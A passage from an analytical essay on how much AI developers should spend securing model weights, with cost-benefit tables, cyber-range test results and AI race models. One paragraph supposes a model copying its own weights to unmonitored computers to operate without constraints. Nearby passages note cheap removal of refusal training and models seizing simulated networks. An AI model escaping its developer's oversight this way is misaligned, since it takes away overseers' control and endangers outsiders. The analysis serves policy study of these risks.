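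Choi presents his numbers as illustrations, not estimates. Like the 2015 extension, his model includes no benefit to outsiders from a breach, so counting outsiders can only call for more caution. But his result is a reason not to judge a developer by its security budget. A developer that keeps its weights on a few isolated machines may spend less on security than one that copies them to dozens of data centres, and still be safer.

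### Losses that the developer cannot pay

Both sums assume the developer takes the whole of L into account, but the people who run a company may not. Suppose the developer's business is worth 1,000 and it owes lenders 600. If a theft destroyed the business, the owners would lose only 400 and the lenders would lose the other 600. A developer run purely for its owners would then spend 47 on security instead of 139, and the chance of theft would be 0.25. Lenders who foresee this could make better security a condition of the loan.

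The same limit applies to outsiders' losses. Even if the law made the developer responsible for all of H, a business worth $1 billion could not pay $10 billion.

### Harm that nobody can price

Gordon and Loeb assume that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million like a certain loss of $1 million. They think this is unrealistic for very large losses, so they say the model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases in which a loss could be catastrophic. The last row of the table is therefore outside the range they intended. Someone who is risk-averse would spend more than the formula recommends.

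Even for someone who is risk-neutral, a small chance of catastrophe can dominate the calculation. Suppose a theft has a 99 percent chance of causing outsiders $300 million in harm and a 1 percent chance of causing them $1 trillion. The average harm is about $10.3 billion, and the socially optimal security spending is $374 million. Nearly all of the average harm comes from the 1 percent chance, which is a guess. If the right figure is 0.1 percent, the optimum falls to $179 million.

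The formula is more useful for deciding whether the developer spends too little than for deciding how much it should spend. In this example, the developer's 139 is too low if the chance of the trillion-dollar outcome is above roughly one in 2,000. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent and someone who puts it at 1 percent would choose different budgets, but both would want a bigger one than the developer's. Someone who puts it at one in a million would conclude the developer spends too much. No formula can settle that disagreement, which is about what a stolen model could do.

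### Thieves who respond, and thieves of different kinds

A single function p(s) combines all thieves into one and holds their efforts fixed. Gordon and Loeb defend combining them by saying there is no reason to think a model with several threats would provide additional insights. That seems wrong for model weights, because the same security can stop a criminal gang but fail against a state.

Suppose that criminals have a 30 percent chance of stealing the weights if the developer spends nothing on security, and each million spent cuts the remaining chance by 2 percent. A state has a 10 percent chance, and each million cuts it by only 0.2 percent. The developer loses 1,000 million if either succeeds, so it spends about 99 million. This lowers the criminals' chance to about 4 percent but leaves the state's at about 8 percent. If theft by the state, but not by criminals, would also do outsiders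 10,000 million of harm, the social optimum is about 357 million. Nearly all of the extra money goes toward stopping the state, which still has about a 5 percent chance. The developer is therefore buying too little of the kind of security that outsiders need, and one could not tell this from the overall 12 percent chance of theft.

The optimal level of security also depends on how the thief reacts. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) describes Gordon and Loeb's model as one-sided, since only the defender makes a decision, and replaces it with one in which the attacker also spends money to maximise his own return. The social sum above omits the thief's spending, although it is one of the two kinds of spending Tullock complained about. It also omits the harm done when a thief switches to another target. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in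 *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, extend the model to include these diverted attacks. If a thief driven away from one developer steals a similar AI model from another, the first developer's spending has protected its own profits without protecting outsiders.

### Steps instead of a curve

In the example, each additional million dollars buys the developer some more security. Real security often comes in steps. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge this and say their ceiling depends on there being no large fixed cost before new security starts to work. RAND's levels are more like steps, because a developer that has done half of what SL4 requires may be no better protected against a state than one at SL3.

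Suppose, again with invented figures, that the developer has only three options. The social totals use the same G and B as before.

| Level | Cost | Chance of theft | Developer's total | Social total if H = 300 | Social total if H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 50 | 0.25 | 300 | 175 | 2,600 |
| SL3 | 140 | 0.10 | 240 | 190 | 1,160 |
| SL4 | 400 | 0.03 | 430 | 415 | 706 |

The developer chooses SL3. Society would choose the same level for any H between 400 and about 3,500, but would prefer SL2 if H is 300 and SL4 if H is 10,000. With a smooth curve, the two choices matched only when H was exactly 800. Because security rises in steps, small differences between private and social losses are harmless, but a stronger incentive changes the developer's choice only if it is enough to move the developer up a whole step.

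Kanai and Matsuura study this problem in Japan, where the economy ministry (METI) plans to rate companies' security from three to five stars. Companies can declare three stars themselves, with confirmation from a security expert, but need an outside body to certify four. In their model, companies get three stars to avoid losing customers and four to win new ones. Their simulations suggest that generous subsidies for three stars can weaken the incentive to pursue four, so companies stop at the minimum. They call this the "checkbox compliance trap". Unlike the companies in the model, AI developers may not gain many customers by showing a rating, so the trap could be worse or simply different for them.

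The cost of a step may also differ between the developer and society. If the slower work at SL4 delays a model by a month and the developer loses a contract to a competitor, part of the developer's cost is a transfer, because the competitor gains the contract. But customers also wait a month longer for a useful model, and the developer does not fully count their loss. The two sums use the same s for convenience, though society's cost could be higher or lower than the developer's.

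### Is a weaker incentive to train the next model a cost?

A developer that expects thieves to take its models has less reason to spend billions on the next one. L covers the developer's own loss, but not what everyone else loses if that model never appears. We can add this as a fifth quantity, I, which makes the net social loss L − G − B + H + I. The developer then spends too little on security if H + I exceeds G + B.

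Economists have normally assumed that I is positive, because inventors capture only part of the value of their inventions. Friedman, Landes and Posner supposed for the sake of argument that I cancels out the gains from competition. In the worked example with H = 300, the developer's choice of 139 would be optimal if I were 500.

For frontier AI, it is unclear whether I is positive. Someone who expects the next model to cure diseases will count a delay as a serious loss. But I is negative for anyone who welcomes the delay because they think developers are already building dangerous systems faster than they can control them. With H = 300 and I = −300, the social optimum is to spend nothing on security. This result is uncomfortable because someone could reach it by being very worried about AI. But it depends on the theft slowing overall progress, and the thief may use the stolen model to go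 faster.

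## How much public harm would the theft of a frontier model add?

So far H, the harm a stolen model does to outsiders, has been an invented number. Nobody has measured it, but recent tests give some idea of what a thief could do with the weights and how long the advantage would last.

H should count only marginal harm, the harm a theft adds to what would have happened anyway. If a gang uses a stolen model to break into a hospital's network, but could have done the same with a free model or by tricking the hosted version, the hospital's loss does not belong in H. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), assesses open-weight models in this way. NTIA thought the added risk of cyberattacks was uncertain, partly because hackers already had free tools and might not change their methods.

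### What a model can do with its safeguards off

NTIA cites researchers who undid the refusal training of a small Meta model for less than $200. A thief could do the same to a stolen model, so the best way to judge what the thief could do with it is to test it with its safeguards switched off.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one test called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that runs from scouting the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to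 clear all cyberattack*, a later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. But the network was an easy target because it had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security, and AISI planted no route into it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The models started without a login and had to take administrative control of the research section. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older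 GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median GPT-6.2 Astra run at 15.4 hours and $168, and the median GPT-6 Astra run at 42.6 hours and $429.

These results come from a small network with no cloud services or real users, where one standard Windows protection was off and nobody was watching for intruders. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to shield from them. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

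OpenAI had reached a similar view of the model's abilities in September 2026, when it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level, the top level in its safety framework.

Real attacks have changed less than the test scores. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which put services out of action. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited weaknesses that were not new, and the AI tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. So the models that attackers can already use are increasing the number of attacks more than the range of what attacks can do. A stolen GPT-6.2 Astra might also add new abilities, if its success on Zero Energy carries over to real networks that people are defending.

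### Biological weapons

The evidence on weapons is weaker. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of AI help with laboratory work, using models from mid-2025, and found no significant uplift. This is some evidence that access to a model does not turn a beginner into a competent biologist. But the trial may have missed a modest effect, and the models were more than a year old by the end of 2026.

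NTIA pointed out in 2024 that information may not be the main obstacle to building a biological weapon. Producing the pathogen also takes expertise and equipment, and a stolen model would help most if the thief already had both. A state programme is more likely to have them than a lone attacker, but it also has its own scientists to consult.

Even a small effect could matter because the possible loss is so large. Suppose an unrestricted model in the wrong hands raises the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar attack by 0.1 percentage points, and the thief has the model four months before everyone else. The theft then adds about $333 million to H, or $3.3 billion if the chance rises by a full percentage point. In the worked example, the thief and the public together gain $800 million. Outsiders' losses exceed those gains once the yearly chance rises by about 0.25 percentage points, and no experiment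 on beginners can distinguish that rise from one of 0.1 points.

### How long the thief stays ahead

A theft matters less if a comparable model will soon be free to download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 short tasks that test particular hacking skills. On the simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets a similar figure by another method. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the newer GLM-5.3 scores as well as closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier.

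The gap is larger on the hardest tasks than these averages suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, tested a stronger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, whereas the best closed models had managed 6 or 7. In another test, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, the best closed models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

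The difference between a 1 in 10 and a 7 in 10 success rate matters more when someone is monitoring the network. If nobody is, an attacker with Kimi K3 can keep trying. Ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time, so the closed model mostly saves effort. If a security team notices the first failed attempt, the attacker may not get a second, and the better model helps much more. A stolen frontier model therefore probably adds little to attacks on neglected networks and more to attacks on well-run ones.

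The free models are also cheaper to use. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* relays WIRED's account of tests by Vals, a company that evaluates AI. An attempt at a simulated break-in cost $2 to $3 with an open-weight DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with an OpenAI model available only to approved users. Across two simulated break-ins, the OpenAI model met about 81 percent of the objectives and the DeepSeek model met 73 percent. The gap was wider on the harder network, where OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21.

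If free models catch up after a few months, a theft gives the thief only a temporary advantage. H is then roughly the stolen model's monthly harm multiplied by the number of months until free models catch up. Suppose the harm is $500 million a month, an invented figure. A lag of 4 months makes H $2,000 million, and a lag of 12 months makes it $6,000 million. The table gives the social optimum, in millions of dollars, for several combinations of monthly harm and lag, with L, G and B as in the worked example. The developer's own choice is 139 throughout.

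| Months until a free model catches up | Optimum if harm is $100 million a month | Optimum if harm is $500 million a month | Optimum if harm is $2 billion a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 103 | 217 |
| 4 | 88 | 217 | 349 |
| 7 | 128 | 269 | 404 |
| 12 | 172 | 321 | 457 |

The measured lags range from 4 to 7 months, and the choice between them changes the answer by only $40 to $55 million. The monthly harm matters more, and we know much less about it. If the harm is $100 million a month, the developer spends somewhat too much with either lag, and if it is $500 million, the developer spends much too little. Spending goes from too much to too little when the harm reaches about $200 million a month for a 4-month lag, or about $114 million for a 7-month lag.

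The table keeps G and B fixed, although the thief's profits and the public's savings would also end sooner if free models caught up sooner. If those gains shrink in proportion to the lag, whether the developer spends too little depends only on whether the harm per month exceeds the gains per month, not on the length of the lag.

### When the lag is the wrong measure

AISI treats the lag as time for people with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before everyone has such a model. A theft takes away some of this time. Suppose that repairs begin when the developer announces a model and take three months, and that a comparable free model appears after four. The free model comes too late to do damage, but a thief who takes the weights on the first day can attack unrepaired systems for three months, so the theft adds three months of harm. If the repairs take ten months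 instead, attackers could have used the free model after four months anyway, so the theft adds four months of harm. The added harm lasts for the lag or the repair time, whichever is shorter.

The added harm also depends on when the theft happens. AISI counts the lag from a model's public release. Someone who steals the weights two months after release gains only two to five months, while someone who steals an unreleased model gains the usual lag plus however long the developer would have kept it private. A thief who stays inside the developer's network can also take each new model and so always remain ahead. A year of bad security then exposes outsiders to twelve months of harm, even if the lag is only four months.

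Some damage also continues after the lag ends. A spy who used the stolen model to get into a ministry's computers can keep that access after a free model comes out. Hospitals and power companies may need years to rebuild what an attack destroyed. Multiplying the monthly rate of harm by the lag works reasonably well for fraud and extortion, but is likely to understate the harm from spying or sabotage.

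It is also unclear whether the lag will stay this short. AISI's figures for 2026 compare open-weight models with closed ones released up to February, and AISI warns that they do not show whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that followed in April. The figures also do not apply to biology or any other field. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models may have abilities comparable to those of the Astra models in 2027.

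### Is a stolen model too expensive to run?

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a different reason to worry less about theft. Early chatbots needed little computing power for inference, which means running a trained model. Newer models work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better if they work for longer. As a rule of thumb, Ord suggests that ten times more computing power for inference improves a model about as much as five times more for its main training.

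He asks what would happen if training stopped growing at about the level of GPT-4 and developers improved their models only by running them for longer. Stolen weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold every year. The thief would still have to pay for the computing power needed to get the improved performance. At the scale at which leading developers run their models, that would cost much more than the training the thief had avoided.

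This argument assumes that the thief wants to run the model at that scale. A thief who wants to sell access to the public does, which is also why Banerjee doubts that resale would be profitable, but a group that wants to break into companies does not. At AISI's median of $168 per run, a thousand runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $168,000. The thief would probably pay more than the price AISI used, because large providers run models more efficiently, but even ten times as much would be less than $1.7 million. Some attacks on real networks would fail where the simulated ones succeeded. Still, the cost of computing is unlikely to stop a criminal group that expects a few large ransoms.

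Hardware may be a bigger problem for criminals than price. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for running Kimi K3, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a study of when developers should publish their weights. A state that trains its own models already has such machines, but a gang would have to rent or hijack them, and either could expose it to the police. A gang using one copy of the model to attack one network at a time could also fit only about 190 runs of 15.4 hours into a four-month lag. Ord's argument therefore limits the monthly harm somewhat, mainly for thieves with little equipment.

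Ord's reasoning fits mass surveillance better. Suppose a government wants a stolen model to read 3,000 words a day from each of 100 million people. At RAND's 2024 upper estimate of half a cent per 750 words, this would cost $2 million a day, or about $730 million a year. Stealing the weights would not reduce that cost. The government would probably use a small free model instead, since sorting messages does not require the best one.

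Ord's premise has also become harder to defend. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for less than half of what GPT-6 Astra needed, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve it at all. So newer weights contain abilities that a thief would otherwise need more computing power to match, if any amount would be enough. Ord explains that this can happen when a developer lets a model work on problems at great length, then trains the next model to give the same answers quickly. Whoever steals the new weights benefits from that long work without paying for it.

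### Would the spread of a model help defenders?

B has so far stood for lower prices and wider access. The spread of models could also reduce harm directly, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged lawmakers in a July 2026 letter not to ban open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder.

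The companies can cite a case from the same month. After an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, the hosted models they tried first refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

Commey turns the argument into a mathematical model with sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and scattered defenders, such as small companies and the volunteers who maintain free software. When a developer withholds an AI model, both groups look for a substitute. They might train one, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign release, and adversaries might also steal one. Adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ_S per year and defenders at λ_D, so their average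 waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. Commey's illustrative values of 0.95 and 0.70 give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

Withholding gives adversaries an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do (λ_S > λ_D). With these values, 61 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders would have a substitute after a year. Publishing the model on the first day would raise both figures to 100 percent, so defenders would gain more access than adversaries. But the largest gain would go to opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would never make the effort to find a substitute.

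The condition therefore does not settle whether a developer should publish. To decide that, Commey compares four policies by adding up the benefits of access, misuse by opportunists, defenders' work and the disadvantage of being unable to recall a published model. The scores in the table have no units, and the one closest to zero is best. The last column gives the share of 2,048 combinations of assumptions in which each policy came first.

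| Policy | What the developer does | Score with the illustrative values | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Hosts the model and decides who may use it | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defenders first | Gives chosen defenders the model early, then publishes the weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open with safeguards | Publishes the weights at once, with refusal training | −1.112 | 43.6% |
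| Open with few restrictions | Publishes the weights at once, with almost no refusal training | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for his assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access wins in 7.7 percent of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3 percent with wide ones. He stresses that the values are illustrative and lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each group needs to find a substitute.

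The model must be applied to theft with some care, because all four of its policies are choices made by the developer. A thief who keeps the weights secret helps adversaries but not defenders, which increases H and leaves B at zero. Commey's case for publishing therefore does not justify such a theft.

In the model, theft is one of several routes to a substitute, and the rates of the routes add up. Suppose theft accounts for 0.20 of the adversaries' total rate of 0.95 per year (this split is invented). Perfect security would then lengthen their average wait from about 12.6 months to 16 months. If theft accounts for 0.85 of the total, the wait would rise to ten years. As with trade secrets, the value of stopping thieves depends on the other routes. A state with its own laboratories has several, while a criminal group may have only the free models.

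A leaked model that anyone can download would help defenders too, but Commey's model does not cover that case either. In it, each group finds its substitute independently, whereas a public leak reaches everyone on the same day. A company that values its reputation would also hesitate to run a model it knew was stolen, while criminals would not, so the defenders' share of the benefit is probably smaller after a leak than after a lawful release.

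Defenders may not need a leak to benefit from a frontier model. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a paper on 13 large American companies that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The number of security flaws they disclosed rose by about 120 percent relative to 267 Chinese technology companies without access, and by about 40 percent relative to 26 large companies elsewhere. Anthropic chose the 13, and the paper counts the flaws they disclosed, not the attacks they prevented. Even so, the results suggest that early access can give large companies part of what they would gain from a leak. Small companies like those in Commey's model still lack that access.

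### How the harm depends on the thief

A state would probably keep a stolen model to itself. Banerjee thinks that publishing it would hurt the state diplomatically, and that the developer could prove the theft by training the model to respond in a recognisable way to a secret phrase. A state has the machines to run the model and the patience to use it on well-defended targets, where a frontier model adds most. It might also sell copies, though Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would buy them. Yet a state with strong laboratories may already have a model nearly as good. Commey considers the extreme case, in which the state's substitute is just as good and the theft adds nothing to what it can do. For such a state, the theft could mainly affect the race between developers. The theft would add the most harm if the thief were a state with skilled hackers and no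 frontier model of its own.

A criminal group wants money and can get it from badly defended targets, against which free models already work some of the time. A stolen frontier model would make the group's attacks more reliable and let it attack better-defended targets, and this advantage would last until free models caught up. The harm would be easier to estimate than the harm done by spies, because extortion only works if the victim knows about it. If the proceeds of extortion do not count as a gain, G and B are both close to zero, and almost any harm to outsiders would make the developer's spending too low.

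An activist who steals the weights to publish them causes the largest B and possibly the largest H. Researchers could study the model, small companies could adapt it, and people whom the developer excludes could use it. NTIA lists similar benefits for open weights, including outside audits and safety research by universities that cannot train such models themselves. But opportunists would also gain a capability they could not get otherwise, and nobody could take it back. Hardware costs would hold some of them off for a while, though less so if others made smaller, cheaper versions of the model. Banerjee thinks such a theft is very unlikely unless attacking becomes much easier than defending.

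Banerjee also includes the possibility that a model copies its own weights to computers its developer does not monitor, so that it can operate without constraints. Neither a competitor nor the public gains from this, so G and B are zero, and any expected harm means that the developer spends too little. The lag does not limit the harm either. A free model of equal ability gives a criminal a substitute for a stolen one, but it does not make an escaped copy less dangerous, and the copy might keep operating after free models had overtaken it.

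Such a model would also start inside the developer's network, behind the defences meant for outsiders. In the Zero Energy tests, the Astra models likewise began with access to internal systems and still had to take control of a hardened network. AISI had told them to do this, so the tests do not show that a model would try it on its own, but they do suggest that a developer cannot rely on a model being unable to do it.

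## Would a theft speed up the race between developers, or remove a reason to race?

Extortion, spying and an escaped copy all harm outsiders through the stolen model itself. A theft may also change how fast developers build the next model, and there are arguments that it would speed them up and that it would slow them down. The first is that a theft takes away the leading developer's lead, and a developer with rivals close behind has less time to make its next model safe. The second is that developers race because the winner expects to keep what it builds, so the prospect of theft gives them a reason to slow down.

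The best security budget depends heavily on which argument is right. If a theft raised the chance of some developer causing a trillion-dollar disaster by one percentage point, it would add $10 billion to H. In the worked example, the best budget for an H of that size was $371 million, compared with the developer's own $139 million. If the theft lowered the chance by one point instead, the best budget would be zero. Even a rise of 0.08 points would equal the $800 million that the thief and the public gain in that example. Someone who thinks a rise and an equal fall are equally likely should leave the race out of the calculation.

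### How a theft could make the race more dangerous

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest competitor. It can spend five of those months testing and fixing its new model and still release it first. If the competitor steals the weights, the two are roughly level, and each further month of testing gives the competitor a chance to get ahead.

The thief may also use the stolen model for AI research, gaining a better research assistant as well as a better product. The fictional scenario *AI 2027* combines both effects. As *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes it, a foreign power obtains the weights of a model called Agent-2, and a sprint to copy and scale up the system eliminates the small remaining safety margin. The scenario illustrates the mechanism, but its ending is invented, so it is not evidence that a real theft would have the same result.

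There is a little evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind more often chose unsafe development, which was faster and helped them catch up. A theft could therefore make the victim less careful if the thief overtakes it. But the thief was behind before the theft, and may become more careful once it has caught up. The participants were playing a simplified game, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

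### Why the prospect of theft could slow the race

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users work on AI risk, makes the opposite argument by imagining two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and only a philanthropist would pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. If nobody could steal a model, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so all of them would have a huge incentive to hurry. Every improvement in security moves the world a little closer to the second extreme.

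Security also affects how much a state has to fear from losing the race. A state that could steal the winner's system would not stay behind for long, so losing matters less to it. If the winner's system is well secured, the loser may never catch up, which gives it a stronger reason to race.

*Hot Take* points out a problem with the argument that the prospect of theft removes a reason to race. States could almost certainly steal models from the leading developers, so investors should be unwilling to pay for AGI, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the stated aim of building it. The post does not explain this. One possibility is that the likely thieves would cost investors little. A foreign intelligence service with a copy of OpenAI's model does not necessarily take OpenAI's customers, and a domestic competitor that openly sold a stolen model would end up in court. A government that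 wants to be the only one with a powerful system loses much more when another government gets a copy. So the prospect of theft probably discourages governments more than it discourages investors.

The post also leaves out misuse by the thief, and acknowledges that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about that.

### One formula for both arguments

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out an early mathematical model of a race to build powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

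A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. It prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

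s = Δ/e

or complete safety if Δ is greater than e.

Both arguments about theft fit into this formula. If the second team steals the leader's model during the race, Δ shrinks and the leader takes fewer precautions. If the loser has a chance of stealing the finished AI after the race, losing is less bad, so e shrinks and the leader takes more precautions.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models how a different way of sharing the prize removes a reason to race. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give a large part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, which affects the teams' choices in the same way as lower enmity, so the leader can take more care over safety. Expected theft also shares the prize, but without the winner's consent.

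This example uses invented numbers to compare the two effects. The leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity (e) is 0.6. A theft during the race cuts the lead to 0.1. After the race, the loser has a 50 percent chance (q = 0.5) of stealing the finished AI, which would leave both teams halfway between winning and losing. That chance lowers effective enmity to e(1 − q)/(1 − qe/2), or about 0.35.

| What happens | Lead | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
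|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Theft during the race | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 83% |
| Loser may steal the finished AI | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 15% |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 72% |

With weak security, both kinds of theft are likely, and in this example the race is more dangerous than it would be without theft. The loser's chance of stealing the finished AI would have to exceed about 74 percent to offset the lost lead. If theft during the race puts the two teams exactly level, the leader takes no precautions at any level of enmity above zero.

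A thief with the weights can also measure exactly how good the leader's model is, and that knowledge could make a race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a chance of disaster of 0 percent if the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows its rival is close behind cuts corners it otherwise would not. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to keep their knowledge to themselves when enmity is high or when capability matters much more than risk-taking. The risk of revealing capability is a further reason to protect weights, though probably a minor one for released models, which anyone can test.

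In the model, the size of the disaster doesn't affect the teams' choices, because they always value it at 0. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this is close to the truth. If a rival will deploy a dangerous AI anyway, a developer suffers the catastrophe whether or not it waits, so even a worse catastrophe does not persuade it to wait. Tan proposes making developers pay for the harm and sharing the prize. If Tan is right, the prospect of theft could persuade developers to wait when fear of disaster can't.

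### The race in Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the reasons developers race and quantifies them. In its model, three developers go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to make later models less dangerous, but it also adds months with models that are already dangerous. A catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three.

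Gan asks how much risk one more month of delay has to remove before a developer will accept it. He measures risk as a hazard that adds up over time, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The answer for a racing developer has three parts:

1. Impatience. Delay postpones the developer's profits, which costs 0.25 percent a month.
2. The hazard externality. A developer that speeds up alone adds only a third of the hazard that all three would add together, yet it gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner. Delay must therefore remove three times as much hazard, or 0.75 percent.
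3. The contest. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win commercial leadership. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. This adds another 7.5 percent.

A racing developer therefore accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by about 8.3 percent. If a rule slowed all three developers equally, their chances of winning would not change and the whole hazard would be counted, so a month's delay would need to reduce it by only 0.25 percent.

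| Situation | Hazard a month's delay must remove | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability. The other two rows follow from those assumptions. If he starts from 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent, so there is much less to gain. How much the contest matters also depends on the order in which he removes the causes. In the 75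 percent scenario, removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 percent. The common rule is also best only for the developers, because the model leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

Gan then supposes that every developer publishes its capability findings at once. All three now work from the same frontier, so the contest to get ahead disappears. The hazard externality disappears as well, because any developer's discovery moves everyone forward and adds to the hazard everyone faces. Each developer then weighs the hazard against the time saved just as the common rule would, and all three slow to the same pace.

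### Does a theft work like publication?

If the race ends when every developer publishes, it might also slow when every developer steals from the others. But an actual theft would differ from the publication Gan describes in several ways, most of which make it less likely to slow anyone down.

A theft gives the thief the victim's AI model but gives the victim none of the thief's research. The victim can no longer pull far ahead of the thief, but the thief can still pull ahead of the victim, so at least one of them still has a reason to race. The theft may also add a competitor, if the thief was too far behind to compete before. In Gan's model, two developers spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. With three developers the figures are 50 and 75 percent, and with four they are 95 and 81 percent. A theft that adds a competitor therefore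 speeds up everyone, at least if the newcomer has its own computing power, as Gan assumes.

Publication slows developers because they know they cannot get ahead. Theft is usually secret, and a victim that has not noticed it still believes it has the lead it lost, so it races as hard as before.

A thief also needs time to get each new model and set it up. If that takes four months, the victim keeps a four-month head start. At the contest strength Gan assumes, this raises the victim's odds against each rival by 35 percent, and its chance of winning against two otherwise equal rivals from 33 to 40 percent. Gan makes the same point about developers who delay publication.

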